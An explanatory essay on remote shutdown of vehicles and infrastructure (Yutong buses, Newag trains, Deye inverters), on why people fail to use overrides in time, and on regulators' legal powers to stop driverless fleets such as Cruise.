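Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* reports that Yutong called remote control "technically impossible". Yutong said that it sends updates only with the operator's approval, and that they affect comfort, display and diagnostic functions but not the vehicle's controls. This does not fully answer Ruter, which was describing what the connection can reach rather than what Yutong sends through it. A promise to seek approval limits the manufacturer only if something on the bus blocks unapproved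 updates. Disabling a bus remotely also does not require the ability to steer it.

Jeppe Gaard of Movia, Denmark's largest public transport company, said that any electric vehicle with online software can in principle be deactivated remotely, as Thubron reports in *Europe fears Chinese EV buses on its roads could be shut down*. The number of vehicles from one maker matters more than the maker's country. MTV Uutiset's *Suomeen on ostettu Kiinasta paljon sähköbusseja, joissa on "tappokytkin"* reports that about half the buses in the Helsinki region are electric and half of those are Yutongs. A single command could therefore affect about a quarter of the fleet, which the authorities reportedly plan to use for evacuations.

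### Polish trains that would not start

In 2022, several Impuls trains in Poland, made by the Polish company Newag, would not restart after Newag's competitors serviced them. There is a dispute over who caused the failures. One workshop, SPS, could find no fault and ran up about 2 million zloty (€462,000) in contract penalties, according to Notes from Poland (2023). The operator sent trains back to Newag, which got them running for an additional fee.

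SPS then hired Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, to examine the control software. Three of them, Redford, q3k and MrTick, in *Breaking "DRM" in Polish trains*, described trains that refused to move a few days after arriving at an "unauthorized" workshop. The group reported several conditions that locked a train:

- It had stood still for a set time, which accounts put at 10 or 21 days.
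- Its satellite position fell within an area that contained a competitor's workshop.
- The calendar reached a certain date. One train, 31WE-015, locks itself on 21 November and 21 December and unlocks itself on the first of the following month.

Woźniak points out in *Newag admits* that the November date matched maintenance planned at an independent workshop in 2021. The researchers unlocked most trains by changing stored settings. They left 31WE-015 alone because its lock was in the program itself, and an altered program would have needed a new safety certificate before the train could legally run. The operator knew about the lock but could not easily remove it.

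Newag denies building in any lock. In *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* (2025), it argues that it had no motive, because maintenance makes up only about 5% of its business and breakdowns damage its reputation. It blames unlicensed interference with the software. In Super Biznes' *Newag chce uchylenia immunitetu posłanki Matysiak! W tle afera z pociągami Impuls*, the company says that an audit it commissioned found no blocking mechanism. It has also said that the control software works without the internet, according to Rollingstock World, but a lock triggered by a date or a place doesn't need a connection.

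The evidence for the locks is stronger than the evidence against them. Woźniak reports that Poland's national computer emergency team considered the researchers' findings trustworthy, and trains belonging to several operators had failed. Newag had suggested that the researchers might have introduced the faults, but it states in its own lawsuit that they installed no modified software. This evidence does not prove who wrote the code. Bilewicz (2024), then acting national prosecutor, told the speaker of parliament that prosecutors in Kraków were investigating whether someone had deceived the users of several dozen Newag trains. No outcome of that investigation appears to be public.

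Newag is suing SPS and members of Dragon Sector for more than 6.4 million zloty in Warsaw and more than 5.1 million in Gdańsk, according to Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026). The researchers' later talk, *We've not been trained for this*, reports that operators told a parliamentary group they had paid Newag more than €20,000 to unlock one train, which took the company ten minutes.

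### Stolen tractors and switched-off inverters

In the spring of 2022 Russian troops took farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine. CNN reported in May that some had travelled more than 1,000 kilometres to Chechnya, where the thieves found that someone had locked them remotely. This is an example of remote disabling in practice, but the account rests largely on one unnamed businessman, who also said that the thieves were looking for a way round the lock and could still sell the machines for parts.

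Few people objected to that use of remote locking. But a manufacturer could use the same kind of lock against a farmer in a dispute with the company, and critics were already faulting Deere for using software to restrict independent repairs.

Locks that restrict where a product can be used can disable equipment that customers have already paid for, as happened with some solar inverters, which turn the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that homes and the grid use. In November 2024, owners in the United States and some other countries found that inverters made by the Chinese company Deye had stopped working. The screens displayed a message that the unit was not allowed in their country and should be returned to the supplier. Sol-Ark, which held the rights to sell Deye's products in the United States, denied switching anything off. Deye reportedly attributed the shutdown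 to an automatic authorisation check.

In May 2025 Reuters separately cited two unnamed people who said that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters. The report did not name the manufacturers or describe anyone using the devices.

A mass shutdown of inverters could affect people who don't own one. Continental Europe's grid has reserves to cover a sudden loss of 3 gigawatts, the combined capacity of 600,000 home inverters of 5 kilowatts each. In November 2024 Lithuania passed a law to block Chinese manufacturers' remote access to solar, wind and battery installations, but only those above 100 kilowatts, which is far larger than a home inverter.

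### Slowing a stolen car for the police

Some carmakers can use their link to help the police end a chase. General Motors says that its OnStar service can reduce a stolen car to idle speed while the brakes and steering keep working, and can block it from restarting, according to OKDIARIO's *Norway tested a Chinese-built bus inside a mountain*. The police do not send the command themselves. A slowdown normally goes like this:

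1. The owner reports the theft to the police and asks OnStar for help.
2. OnStar confirms the police report and locates the car by satellite.
3. Officers find the car and tell OnStar that they can see it and that it is safe to slow it there.
4. OnStar sends the command, and the engine gradually loses power.

The third step guards against slowing the wrong car, or slowing the right car while it is on a railway crossing. It also requires the police to catch up with the car first. Because the procedure starts with the owner's report, it does not help against a suspect who flees in their own car.

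Checks that have nothing to do with safety can also cause delay. In February 2023 a thief in Libertyville, Illinois, drove off in a Volkswagen with a two-year-old boy inside. When a detective asked Volkswagen's tracking service where the car was, the representative first demanded $150 because the subscription had lapsed. The police found the boy by other means. Volkswagen called the representative's response a serious breach of its procedure, which was supposed to waive such checks in an emergency.

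### The dispute over impaired-driving technology

A 2021 US law requires the Department of Transportation to set a standard for technology in new cars that detects an impaired driver and can "prevent or limit" the car's operation. The system may monitor how the person drives, measure blood alcohol without the driver having to do anything, or do both. The department missed the November 2024 deadline for the rule.

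Opponents call this a government "kill switch". In November 2023 Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, tried to block its funding, but the House of Representatives rejected his amendment by 229 votes to 201. The "kill switch" label is misleading because the law describes an automatic system inside the car and does not require a remote link or give the police any way to stop a car. But it also does not specify who may see the system's data or forbid carmakers to connect the system to the internet, so the worry about later uses is reasonable.

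Supporters have a strong case that such technology would save lives, and the law cites an estimate that it could prevent more than 9,400 deaths a year. The harder objection is that it could also stop sober drivers. If a system wrongly judged a sober driver to be impaired on one trip in 1,000, someone who makes 1,000 trips a year would be unable to start the car about once a year. In a country with 100 million such cars, that would mean about 100 million wrongful refusals a year. Some of those drivers would be on the way to hospital or leaving a wildfire. A temporary override would help them, but drunk drivers would use it too.

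### When the wrong person sends the command

A remote stop works for anyone who can send a valid command. In 2010 more than 100 customers of a car dealer in Austin, Texas, found that their cars would not start or that the horns would not stop. The dealer had fitted the cars with devices so that it could immobilise them if customers fell behind on their loans. Police traced the commands to a former employee, who had used a colleague's account.

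In August 2023, unauthorised radio signals stopped about twenty trains in north-western Poland. The news site Notes from Poland reported that a policeman was among those detained. The railway's emergency stop signal required no authentication, so that any driver who noticed a danger could stop every train nearby without logging in or asking a controller.

Engineers have several defences, and most of them make a legitimate stop a little harder:

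| Defence | How it works | Cost in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated commands | The sender adds a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and the machine checks it | The check takes a fraction of a second, but an official whose key has expired cannot stop anything |
| Separate permissions to stop and to start | More people can stop the machine than can restart it | A machine stopped by mistake stays put until the right person is available |
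| Two-person approval | A second person must agree before the command goes out | The second person may be slow to answer |
| Local refusal | The machine rejects or delays a command that would be dangerous where it is | A faulty sensor can block a stop that somebody needs |
| Logs | A record shows who sent each command and when | None, but a log only helps afterwards |

Two-person approval adds the most delay of these measures, which matters when seconds count. A stolen car at 100 km/h travels about 830 metres while a second person takes 30 seconds to answer. That delay is hard to justify for a command to a single car, but it is acceptable for one that would disable a thousand buses, because few emergencies call for stopping them all at once. A sensible rule would therefore let one trained person stop one vehicle and require a second person's approval to stop a whole fleet.

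Separate permissions work best when stopping the machine is nearly harmless. They protect people much less when the machine is a bus in an evacuation or an inverter that supplies a home with power, because an attacker can do the intended harm just by stopping it.

Signatures keep out impostors, but they would not stop Yutong, whose commands would carry a valid signature. The Norwegian worry is about Yutong itself, or a government that could give it orders, and only a check controlled by someone else, such as the bus's owner, addresses that.

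### Whether owners should be able to cut the link

The simplest such check is to let the owner disconnect the machine. Some Finnish bus operators have already done this, MTV Uutiset reports. They lose remote fault-finding, and the disconnection may affect repairs under warranty. An owner who cuts the link also stops receiving fixes for dangerous software unless a workshop installs them. Private car owners lose the stolen-vehicle service too, and a thief could also use a disconnect switch that is easy to reach.

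Removing a vehicle's SIM card may not be enough to cut its remote link. Breivik and Tjomsland (2026), in *ITS Norway mener*, object to claims in the Norwegian press that it is. Tjomsland belongs to the project behind the bus tests, and the two write that nobody demonstrated in 2025 that removing the card works. The testers had only suggested isolating the whole communication module. A modern vehicle can also communicate by Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or satellite, and a SIM built into a chip may be hard to find. Breivik and Tjomsland said further tests would follow in the autumn of 2026.

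Ruter prefers to keep the connection and control it. Its engineers found only one route from outside to the bus's critical functions, so they could put a barrier there and delay incoming updates for inspection. This preserves most of the connection's benefits, but Breivik and Tjomsland note that the maker encrypts its updates and treats them as its intellectual property, so an operator might be able to delay an update but not tell what it does. Ruter also expects controlling the connection to get harder as driver-assistance systems connect a bus's parts more closely.

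Manufacturers argue that outsiders who interfere with control software can endanger passengers. Newag wants any train with signs of such interference withdrawn until the licence holder has checked it. This is a serious concern for brakes and doors, and railway certification exists for the same reason. But it is a much weaker defence of a lock that disables a train with no faults, or of a rule that only the manufacturer may look for such a lock. In a 2021 case about other software, the EU's Court of Justice held that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program to correct errors, even by disabling a function. Newag replies that neither the operator nor SPS had lawfully acquired the control software.

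For buses, trains and power equipment that the public depends on, the owner has the better case. The owner should be able to disconnect the machine, run it safely without the maker and reconnect it for updates. A buyer can most easily secure this before signing the contract. Changing plans afterwards can be expensive, whatever the reason. *Avbestilte kinesiske busser* (Storheim and Bakken, 2026) reports that a Chinese supplier is claiming half a billion kroner from the Norwegian bus company Unibuss, which withdrew from a purchase.

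Norway's transport ministry has proposed security guidance for public buyers and an exemption from the zero-emission rule for buses where national security requires it, according to Tu.no's *Frykter at utenlandske busser kan true norsk sikkerhet* (2026). The exemption would widen the choice of suppliers, but Breivik and Tjomsland point out that modern diesel buses also run on software.

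## Whether people use an override in time

An override, such as a bus owner's power to disconnect the manufacturer, protects people only if somebody uses it before harm is done. That person has to notice the danger, understand that stopping the machine would help, have permission to stop it, and then act.

### The escalator at Davis station

Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey, a 40-year-old carpenter, fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, near Boston. The steps caught his clothes and pulled his shirt tight around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5.21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

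Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that about a dozen people walked past him. Two riders briefly pulled at him before moving on, so at least some people noticed he was in trouble and wanted to help. They were also allowed to stop the escalator. The Nightly's *Escalator accident* reports that the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs the station, says anyone can press the red button in an emergency. The video cannot show whether the riders overlooked the button, did not realise the moving steps were choking him, or expected someone else to help.

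The staff were slow too. The inspector on duty had started at 4.45 and was doing the station's opening checks, according to Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026). Accounts differ on when someone first called the emergency services. Elevator World puts the first call about 18 minutes after the fall, while Infobae, citing NBC Boston, reports that nobody had contacted them by the time the escalator stopped.

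McCluskey's family blamed both the late response and the riders' indifference. But Perez cites a study of security footage from several countries, which found that at least one bystander stepped in during nine out of ten public conflicts. However, a fight is easier to recognise than a man choking on his own shirt, and bystanders can break up a fight without having to find a button.

After the video came out in May, the MBTA began showing riders on station screens where the stop buttons are, according to Particle.news' *MBTA Rolls Out Escalator Safety PSAs After Davis Square Death*. In June, passers-by pressed the button when an escalator caught someone's clothing, and rescuers freed the person unhurt (City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026)). On 31 July, someone fell on an escalator at Davis itself and hurt a hand. Axios (2026) reported that a bystander pressed the button, and WHDH's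 *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) identified the bystander as the person just ahead, who was close enough to see the fall. Two cases are too few to credit the campaign, but they show that a bystander who knows about the button can easily intervene.

### Noticing, after hours of nothing

The riders at Davis had no duty to watch the escalator. Rafaela Vasquez did have a duty to watch the road. On the night of 18 March 2018 she sat at the wheel of an Uber test car that was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, so that she could take over if necessary. The car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds:

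- At 5.6 seconds before impact, the car's sensors detected Herzberg. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and did not predict that she would cross the car's path.
- At 1.2 seconds, the software recognised that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting, to avoid braking hard for false alarms.
- At 0.2 seconds, a warning sounded. The car was about 3.5 metres from Herzberg.
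- At 0.02 seconds, Vasquez took control by turning the wheel. She braked after the impact.

Vasquez had been looking away from the road for about a third of the trip, and her phone was streaming a television programme. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

It is hard to stay attentive to a machine that seldom fails. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer for an occasional double jump, and they missed noticeably more jumps after the first half-hour. Uber had reduced its crews from two people to one some months before the crash. The NTSB criticised the company for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works.

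### Understanding that the machine is wrong

Even people who are paying attention may show automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to assume that nothing is wrong because the machine has raised no alarm.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested both forms in 1999 with 80 students in a simple flight simulator. Some students had only gauges to monitor. Others had the same gauges and a computer aid that was usually right, and the researchers told them that the gauges were always reliable. When the aid failed to point out an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with only the gauges. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

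Mosier and her colleagues found similar errors among airline pilots, not only among students in a laboratory, who have little at stake. In a simulator, pilots who received a false engine fire warning shut the engine down even though its other instruments read normally.

People may also keep trusting a machine they have just watched fail. In 2016 Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech had a robot guide people to a meeting room, and for some it took a wrong turn or went in circles. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot to an exit it indicated rather than leaving the way they had come in. They may have guessed the fire was staged, which would make following the robot less risky than it looked.

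People in these experiments had clear evidence that the machine was wrong. The 737 MAX crews had a harder task, because several warnings sounded at once and none identified the software that was pushing the nose down.

### Having permission to stop

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* says that human intervention gives limited protection when operators lack "the information, time, or authority" to act. Lack of authority was a problem on 6 July 1988, when the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea exploded and burned, killing 167 people. Two connected platforms kept pumping oil and gas towards it after the first explosion. Their managers could have shut down production, but a restart might have taken days, and the manager of one, Claymore, did not have permission from the company's onshore control centre.

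Employees who are allowed to override a system may also hold back if they expect trouble for doing so. Herrmann (2026) argues in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* that many workers will reject a computer's recommendation only if their organisation backs such decisions. Authorised people can also be too busy, like the remote staff who could not keep up with Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power cut.

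### Acting before it is too late

Driving researchers have measured the last step most closely. In conditionally automated driving, the car drives itself until it meets something it cannot handle, then asks the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on these requests. It defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%.

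A 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues found average takeover times between 0.69 and 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72. Four manufacturers' reports on 1,143 takeovers in real cars gave a mean of 1.14 seconds. Those cars had test drivers who expected to intervene, which probably explains part of the difference. Traffic also affects takeover times. In one experiment, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds on a quiet road and 3.52 in dense traffic.

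The drivers who are slowest to take over are the most likely to crash, and an average doesn't show how slow they are. In *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction*, 304 takeovers took 3.98 seconds on average, but the slowest took 16.3. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 110 metres in the average time and 450 metres in the longest. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes road tests in which two cars alerted the driver to take over about half a second before they left their lane, which is far less than either of those times.

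A longer warning usually makes a takeover safer, but not faster. Research summarised in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* found that drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning and most safely with seven. *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* likewise found that drivers with less time reacted sooner but handled the car more roughly. But drivers may mistake a very early warning for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest that the car should predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer, though they say this needs more research.

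A driver can still be in danger after first touching the brake. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, 30 people in a simulator reacted in 3.12 seconds on average. The gap to the car ahead did not significantly affect their reaction time, but it did affect how long they then needed to bring the car under control.

In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) found a similar delay on real roads. They collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers whose cars controlled speed and steering under the driver's supervision. These drivers often intervene without a request from the car. Wang and Zhou selected 6,206 cases in which the driver only stayed in lane or followed another car. In 65.6% of the cases where the driver braked or steered, the intervention began before the system switched off.

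In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the driver took over. Wang and Zhou calculated the time to collision in these cases by dividing the gap by the closing speed. In 78.5% of them, it fell lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

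Drivers intervene when a gap is already closing, and brakes need time to work, so taking over may not have made matters worse. The data also cannot include drivers who should have taken over and never did. Still, the finding means that a car's automatic collision protection should stay on for a few seconds after the driver takes control.

### Making a stop cheaper

Herrmann argues that people also avoid an emergency stop if it means a costly interruption and an awkward restart. Instead, they let the process run or find an unofficial workaround. His example is a lorry's emergency braking assistant, which can brake needlessly when a car joins the motorway just in front. Some drivers switch the assistant off near junctions and then forget to switch it back on.

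He proposes an option between a full shutdown and doing nothing, which he calls intervention. The lorry driver would press a button that suspends the assistant for a set time. The assistant would then switch itself back on and signal that it had done so. Other interventions include taking over briefly or changing a threshold for a single case. The system keeps running in the background and records each intervention, so that engineers can permanently change a setting that people keep overriding.

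Herrmann does not test any of this, and he gives no data for the claim that people avoid costly stops, although Piper Alpha fits it. He derives his levels of intervention from a theory of how people plan actions, and acknowledges that nobody has built a complete system of the kind he describes. He also points out that interventions are difficult to test in a laboratory because they respond to rare problems that researchers cannot easily anticipate or reproduce.

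The proposal suits the lorry because resuming restores a protection, but easy resumption is a bad idea when a machine is safer stopped. On an escalator, for example, a timer could restart the steps with someone's sleeve still caught in them. In another of his examples, a driver pauses a self-parking car while a group of small children passes. The driver should decide when the car moves again, since a timer would run out whether or not the last child was clear.

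### Stopping when nothing is wrong

Operators can also stop a machine needlessly, or stop the wrong one. On 8 January 1989 a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737. The crew felt severe vibration, smelled smoke and shut down the right engine, which was working. The vibration happened to ease, which seemed to confirm their choice. The left engine failed as they approached the airport, and the aircraft crashed near Kegworth, England, killing 47 people. Some passengers and cabin crew had seen flames from the left engine and heard the captain refer to the right one, but none of them told him what they had seen.

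Anyone who supervises a machine has to choose how much evidence to demand before stopping it. Suppose a supervisor faces 10,000 situations that look odd, of which 100 are truly dangerous. With invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

| The supervisor stops the machine when danger seems | Dangers stopped | Dangers missed | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 60 | 40 | 20 |
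| Likely | 85 | 15 | 300 |
| Possible | 98 | 2 | 2,000 |

Lowering the threshold for stopping from "almost certain" to "likely" catches 25 more dangers but causes 280 more needless stops, or about 11 for each extra danger caught. Lowering it again to "possible" catches another 13 dangers, with about 131 more needless stops for each. This second change is worthwhile only if a missed danger does more than about 131 times as much harm as a needless stop.

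For a single decision, the supervisor should stop the machine when

p > N ÷ (N + M)

where p is the probability that the danger is real, N is the harm from a needless stop and M is the harm from a missed danger. If missing a danger is 99 times as bad, a 1% chance is enough. On a nearly empty escalator at five in the morning, a needless stop would have cost almost nothing, so even a slight suspicion justified pressing the button. A chemical plant needs stronger evidence because an abrupt halt can cause a release of its own.

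The formula leaves out the effect of repeated false alarms. People learn to ignore or disable a system that keeps stopping for nothing, as the lorry drivers did. Uber added a one-second delay to avoid needless braking, but this left the car almost no time to brake when the danger was real. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas software that had recognised Herzberg earlier could have reduced both.

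### Oversight that people cannot perform

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that the policies often assume abilities that people lack. Reviewers miss an algorithm's mistakes, and they also overrule it when it is right. He thinks requiring oversight can then do harm by making a faulty system look safe and letting the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility for it. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before using it.

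His argument is strongest for judgements such as whether a defendant is likely to reoffend, where the reviewer may never learn the right answer. It is weaker for dangers that people can see, such as a fallen rider on an escalator. His demand for evidence still applies well to test cars, because Uber could have measured how often its operators looked at the road.

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that after an accident, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for the failure, which protects the technology and its makers. She calls this the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and Air France flight 447.

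The Tempe case fits this pattern. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the next year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. She was not just a scapegoat, since the NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, but it also listed Uber's weak safety culture as a contributing cause. Punishing her does little to keep other operators alert.

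### What helps people stop in time

Practice improves performance, at least in the short term. In Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis, drivers who had already experienced one takeover in an experiment were quicker at the next. Elin Bahner and colleagues (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with a computer aid, and let some of them see the aid fail during training. Those people later checked its advice more thoroughly, although some checks remained incomplete.

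Trained staff with a clear role can act very quickly. In 2009 a woman fell onto the track at North Station in Boston, on the same transit system as Davis. WBUR's *MBTA Security Camera Captures Orange Line Near-Miss* (2009) reports that the driver of an approaching train had 27 seconds to stop. Passengers waved at the driver from the platform, an inspector radioed her to brake, and she stopped the train inches from the woman.

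The best evidence that clear authority helps comes from medicine. In a project in Michigan's intensive care units, which Peter Pronovost and colleagues described in 2006, nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a hygiene step while inserting a catheter into a large vein. The median rate of bloodstream infections fell from 2.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to zero within three months. The project also introduced checklists and training and had no control group, so the drop cannot be credited to the nurses' authority alone.

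Displays help more when they let people judge for themselves. In 2001 Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder compared 27 pilots in simulated icing. One group's display showed where ice was forming, another's told them what to do, and a third group had neither. Both displays helped when they were accurate, but pilots who got wrong information or instructions did worse than those without a display, and wrong instructions did more damage than wrong information. Jalaeian and colleagues similarly recommend showing a reading in context. For example, a marathon runner's naturally low heart rate can keep setting off a hospital alarm, and staff who can see the patient's usual rate will know why.

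None of these measures lets a person react in time to a hazard that leaves only one second, so the machine has to stop by itself. In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without collision warnings and automatic braking. A warning alone reduced the rate of crashes into the vehicle ahead by 27%, and a warning with automatic braking reduced it by 50%.

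The Volvo that killed Herzberg came with automatic braking, but Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with the braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three.

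## Who has the legal authority to limit or stop a machine

Uber set the limits on its test car, a Volvo, and did not need a regulator's approval to switch off the car's automatic braking. Eight days after the car killed Herzberg, Arizona's governor suspended the company's tests in the state.

### Four separate powers

Legal authority over a machine consists of at least four powers, which people often confuse. For a driverless taxi, they are:

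- setting a limit in advance, such as the roads and weather in which the car may drive
- ordering a stop in an emergency, before anyone has established what went wrong
- withdrawing the company's permission to operate
- allowing a restart.

One body seldom holds all four powers. A San Francisco fire officer can use an emergency geofencing message to keep Waymo's cars out of a street, but cannot suspend Waymo's permit. California's DMV can, but it has no staff at the fire. People who call for a "kill switch" may mean either power. The fire officer only has to see a fire to act, while the DMV needs reason to think that a whole fleet is unsafe.

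### Federal standards, state permits and city streets

In the United States, NHTSA sets safety standards for new vehicles, and manufacturers certify their own compliance, so a new model needs no federal approval before it goes on sale. If NHTSA finds a safety defect, it can order a recall after investigating and hearing the manufacturer's side. The FAA can ground aircraft immediately, but Congress has not given NHTSA a similar general power to take vehicles off the road. NHTSA also has no standard for how well automated driving software must drive.

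States have filled part of that gap because they already license drivers and write traffic laws. In California, a driverless taxi company needs a permit from the DMV and, to charge fares, another from the Public Utilities Commission. *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (San Francisco City Attorney, 2023) describes the two agencies' authority as overlapping. San Francisco does not issue these permits, so it had to ask the commission to impose safety requirements before letting driverless taxi fleets expand.

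Cities can still close streets and direct traffic. California's Senate Bill 1246 will let cities in the state sue when driverless cars block emergency crews, but it won't let them suspend a fleet. Since 2017, Texas has barred its cities from regulating driverless cars.

The federal government may take a larger role. On 3 September 2026 the US Department of Transportation published a national strategy for automated vehicles. According to Legal 500, the strategy announces work towards performance standards for automated driving but creates no new binding obligations. State permits therefore remain in force for now.

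Under federal law, once a national vehicle standard covers an aspect of performance, a state may not enforce a different standard for it. A federal rule on how cars must respond to sirens could therefore displace a stricter California rule. State traffic and insurance laws are less likely to be displaced. Whether a state could still suspend a company whose cars met the federal standard would depend on the wording of that standard and on the courts.

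### How California suspended Cruise

On the night of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over, which is usually safer than staying in the traffic lane. The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while pulling over, at up to 7 mph (11 km/h).

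Cruise met the DMV and the highway patrol the next day. California DMV (2023) wrote in its suspension order that the video Cruise played ended at the first stop and that Cruise did not mention the second movement. The DMV heard about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise said at the time that it had shown the DMV everything.

The DMV suspended Cruise on 24 October, 22 days after the accident and 11 days after it received the full video. It cited the car's behaviour and Cruise's failure to disclose that behaviour. The car had been operating under Cruise's permit for public service, but the DMV also suspended the permit for driverless tests because the test cars might behave in the same way. Cruise could still test with a safety driver. It could ask for a hearing, but this would not delay the suspension. Police could impound any car that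 kept running in violation of the suspension. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date and required Cruise to satisfy the department before reinstatement.

The order applied only in California, but Cruise itself halted its driverless cars elsewhere and recalled all 950 of its vehicles for a software update, Silicon UK reported in *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*. Its founder resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and a quarter of its staff, according to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*.

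Cruise also misled the federal regulator, NHTSA, by omitting the dragging from its written report, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day but did not correct the omission in a second report ten days after the accident. The company agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, and prosecutors can revive the charge if it breaks the terms of a three-year agreement. NHTSA separately fined it $1.5 million, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

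Losing the permits mattered more to Cruise than these fines, which were small for a company that needed $850 million from its owner, General Motors, to keep going into early 2025. Cruise had resumed driving with safety drivers in Dallas and Houston when General Motors announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding the driverless taxi business, as Mathews (2024) reported in *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business*. The suspension was one reason, but General Motors had also decided that the business would cost too much to develop.

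### Penalties short of a suspension

In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV had asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. The department can now order such a cut. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), which the state adopted in April 2026, sets out a range of responses:

1. A police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance. The company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks the driving as dangerous. The rule attaches no fine to the notice.
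2. The DMV can demand information about an incident. Failing to answer is a ground for suspension.
3. The DMV can restrict the fleet's size, area, road types or hours, or require a person in each car.
4. It can suspend or revoke the permit, normally after 30 days' notice.

The DMV can skip the notice if it finds an imminent hazard or if the company has misrepresented safety information. It can also immediately suspend cars whose driving software is under an open federal recall, so a recall can lead to a stop that NHTSA could not order at once.

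In November 2026, the California DMV ordered Waymo off the state's freeways but let its cars keep driving on city streets. A regulator that can only suspend a whole fleet may wait longer for evidence, because a full suspension disrupts more service.

After an immediate order, the company has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days. The order stays in force in the meantime, and the company must show why a suspension should not continue. The hearing officer is the DMV's director or someone the director appoints, so the department that issued the order also reviews it. To have a restriction lifted, the company submits data on how it has corrected the problem, and the DMV decides whether the correction is good enough.

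Under these rules, the owner of an autonomous car can lose automated driving because of a fault in someone else's car. If the DMV suspends the manufacturer's permit, the manufacturer must stop further use of the affected feature on public streets and tell owners why.

### Texas gives the company time to correct

Since 28 May 2026, companies have needed authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) to run driverless vehicles commercially in the state. Under TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, a company must state that its vehicles carry a recording device, can obey traffic law and can reach a safe state if the driving system fails. The company must also have given the state police a plan for emergency crews. The authorisation costs nothing and does not expire.

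TxDMV can restrict or withdraw the authorisation, while state and local police enforce traffic law. TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) announced an online complaint process for members of the public to report dangerous vehicles. But TxDMV may act only if a vehicle is unsafe and its operation has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. A car that delays an ambulance for two minutes, as one did in Austin, might not meet that test.

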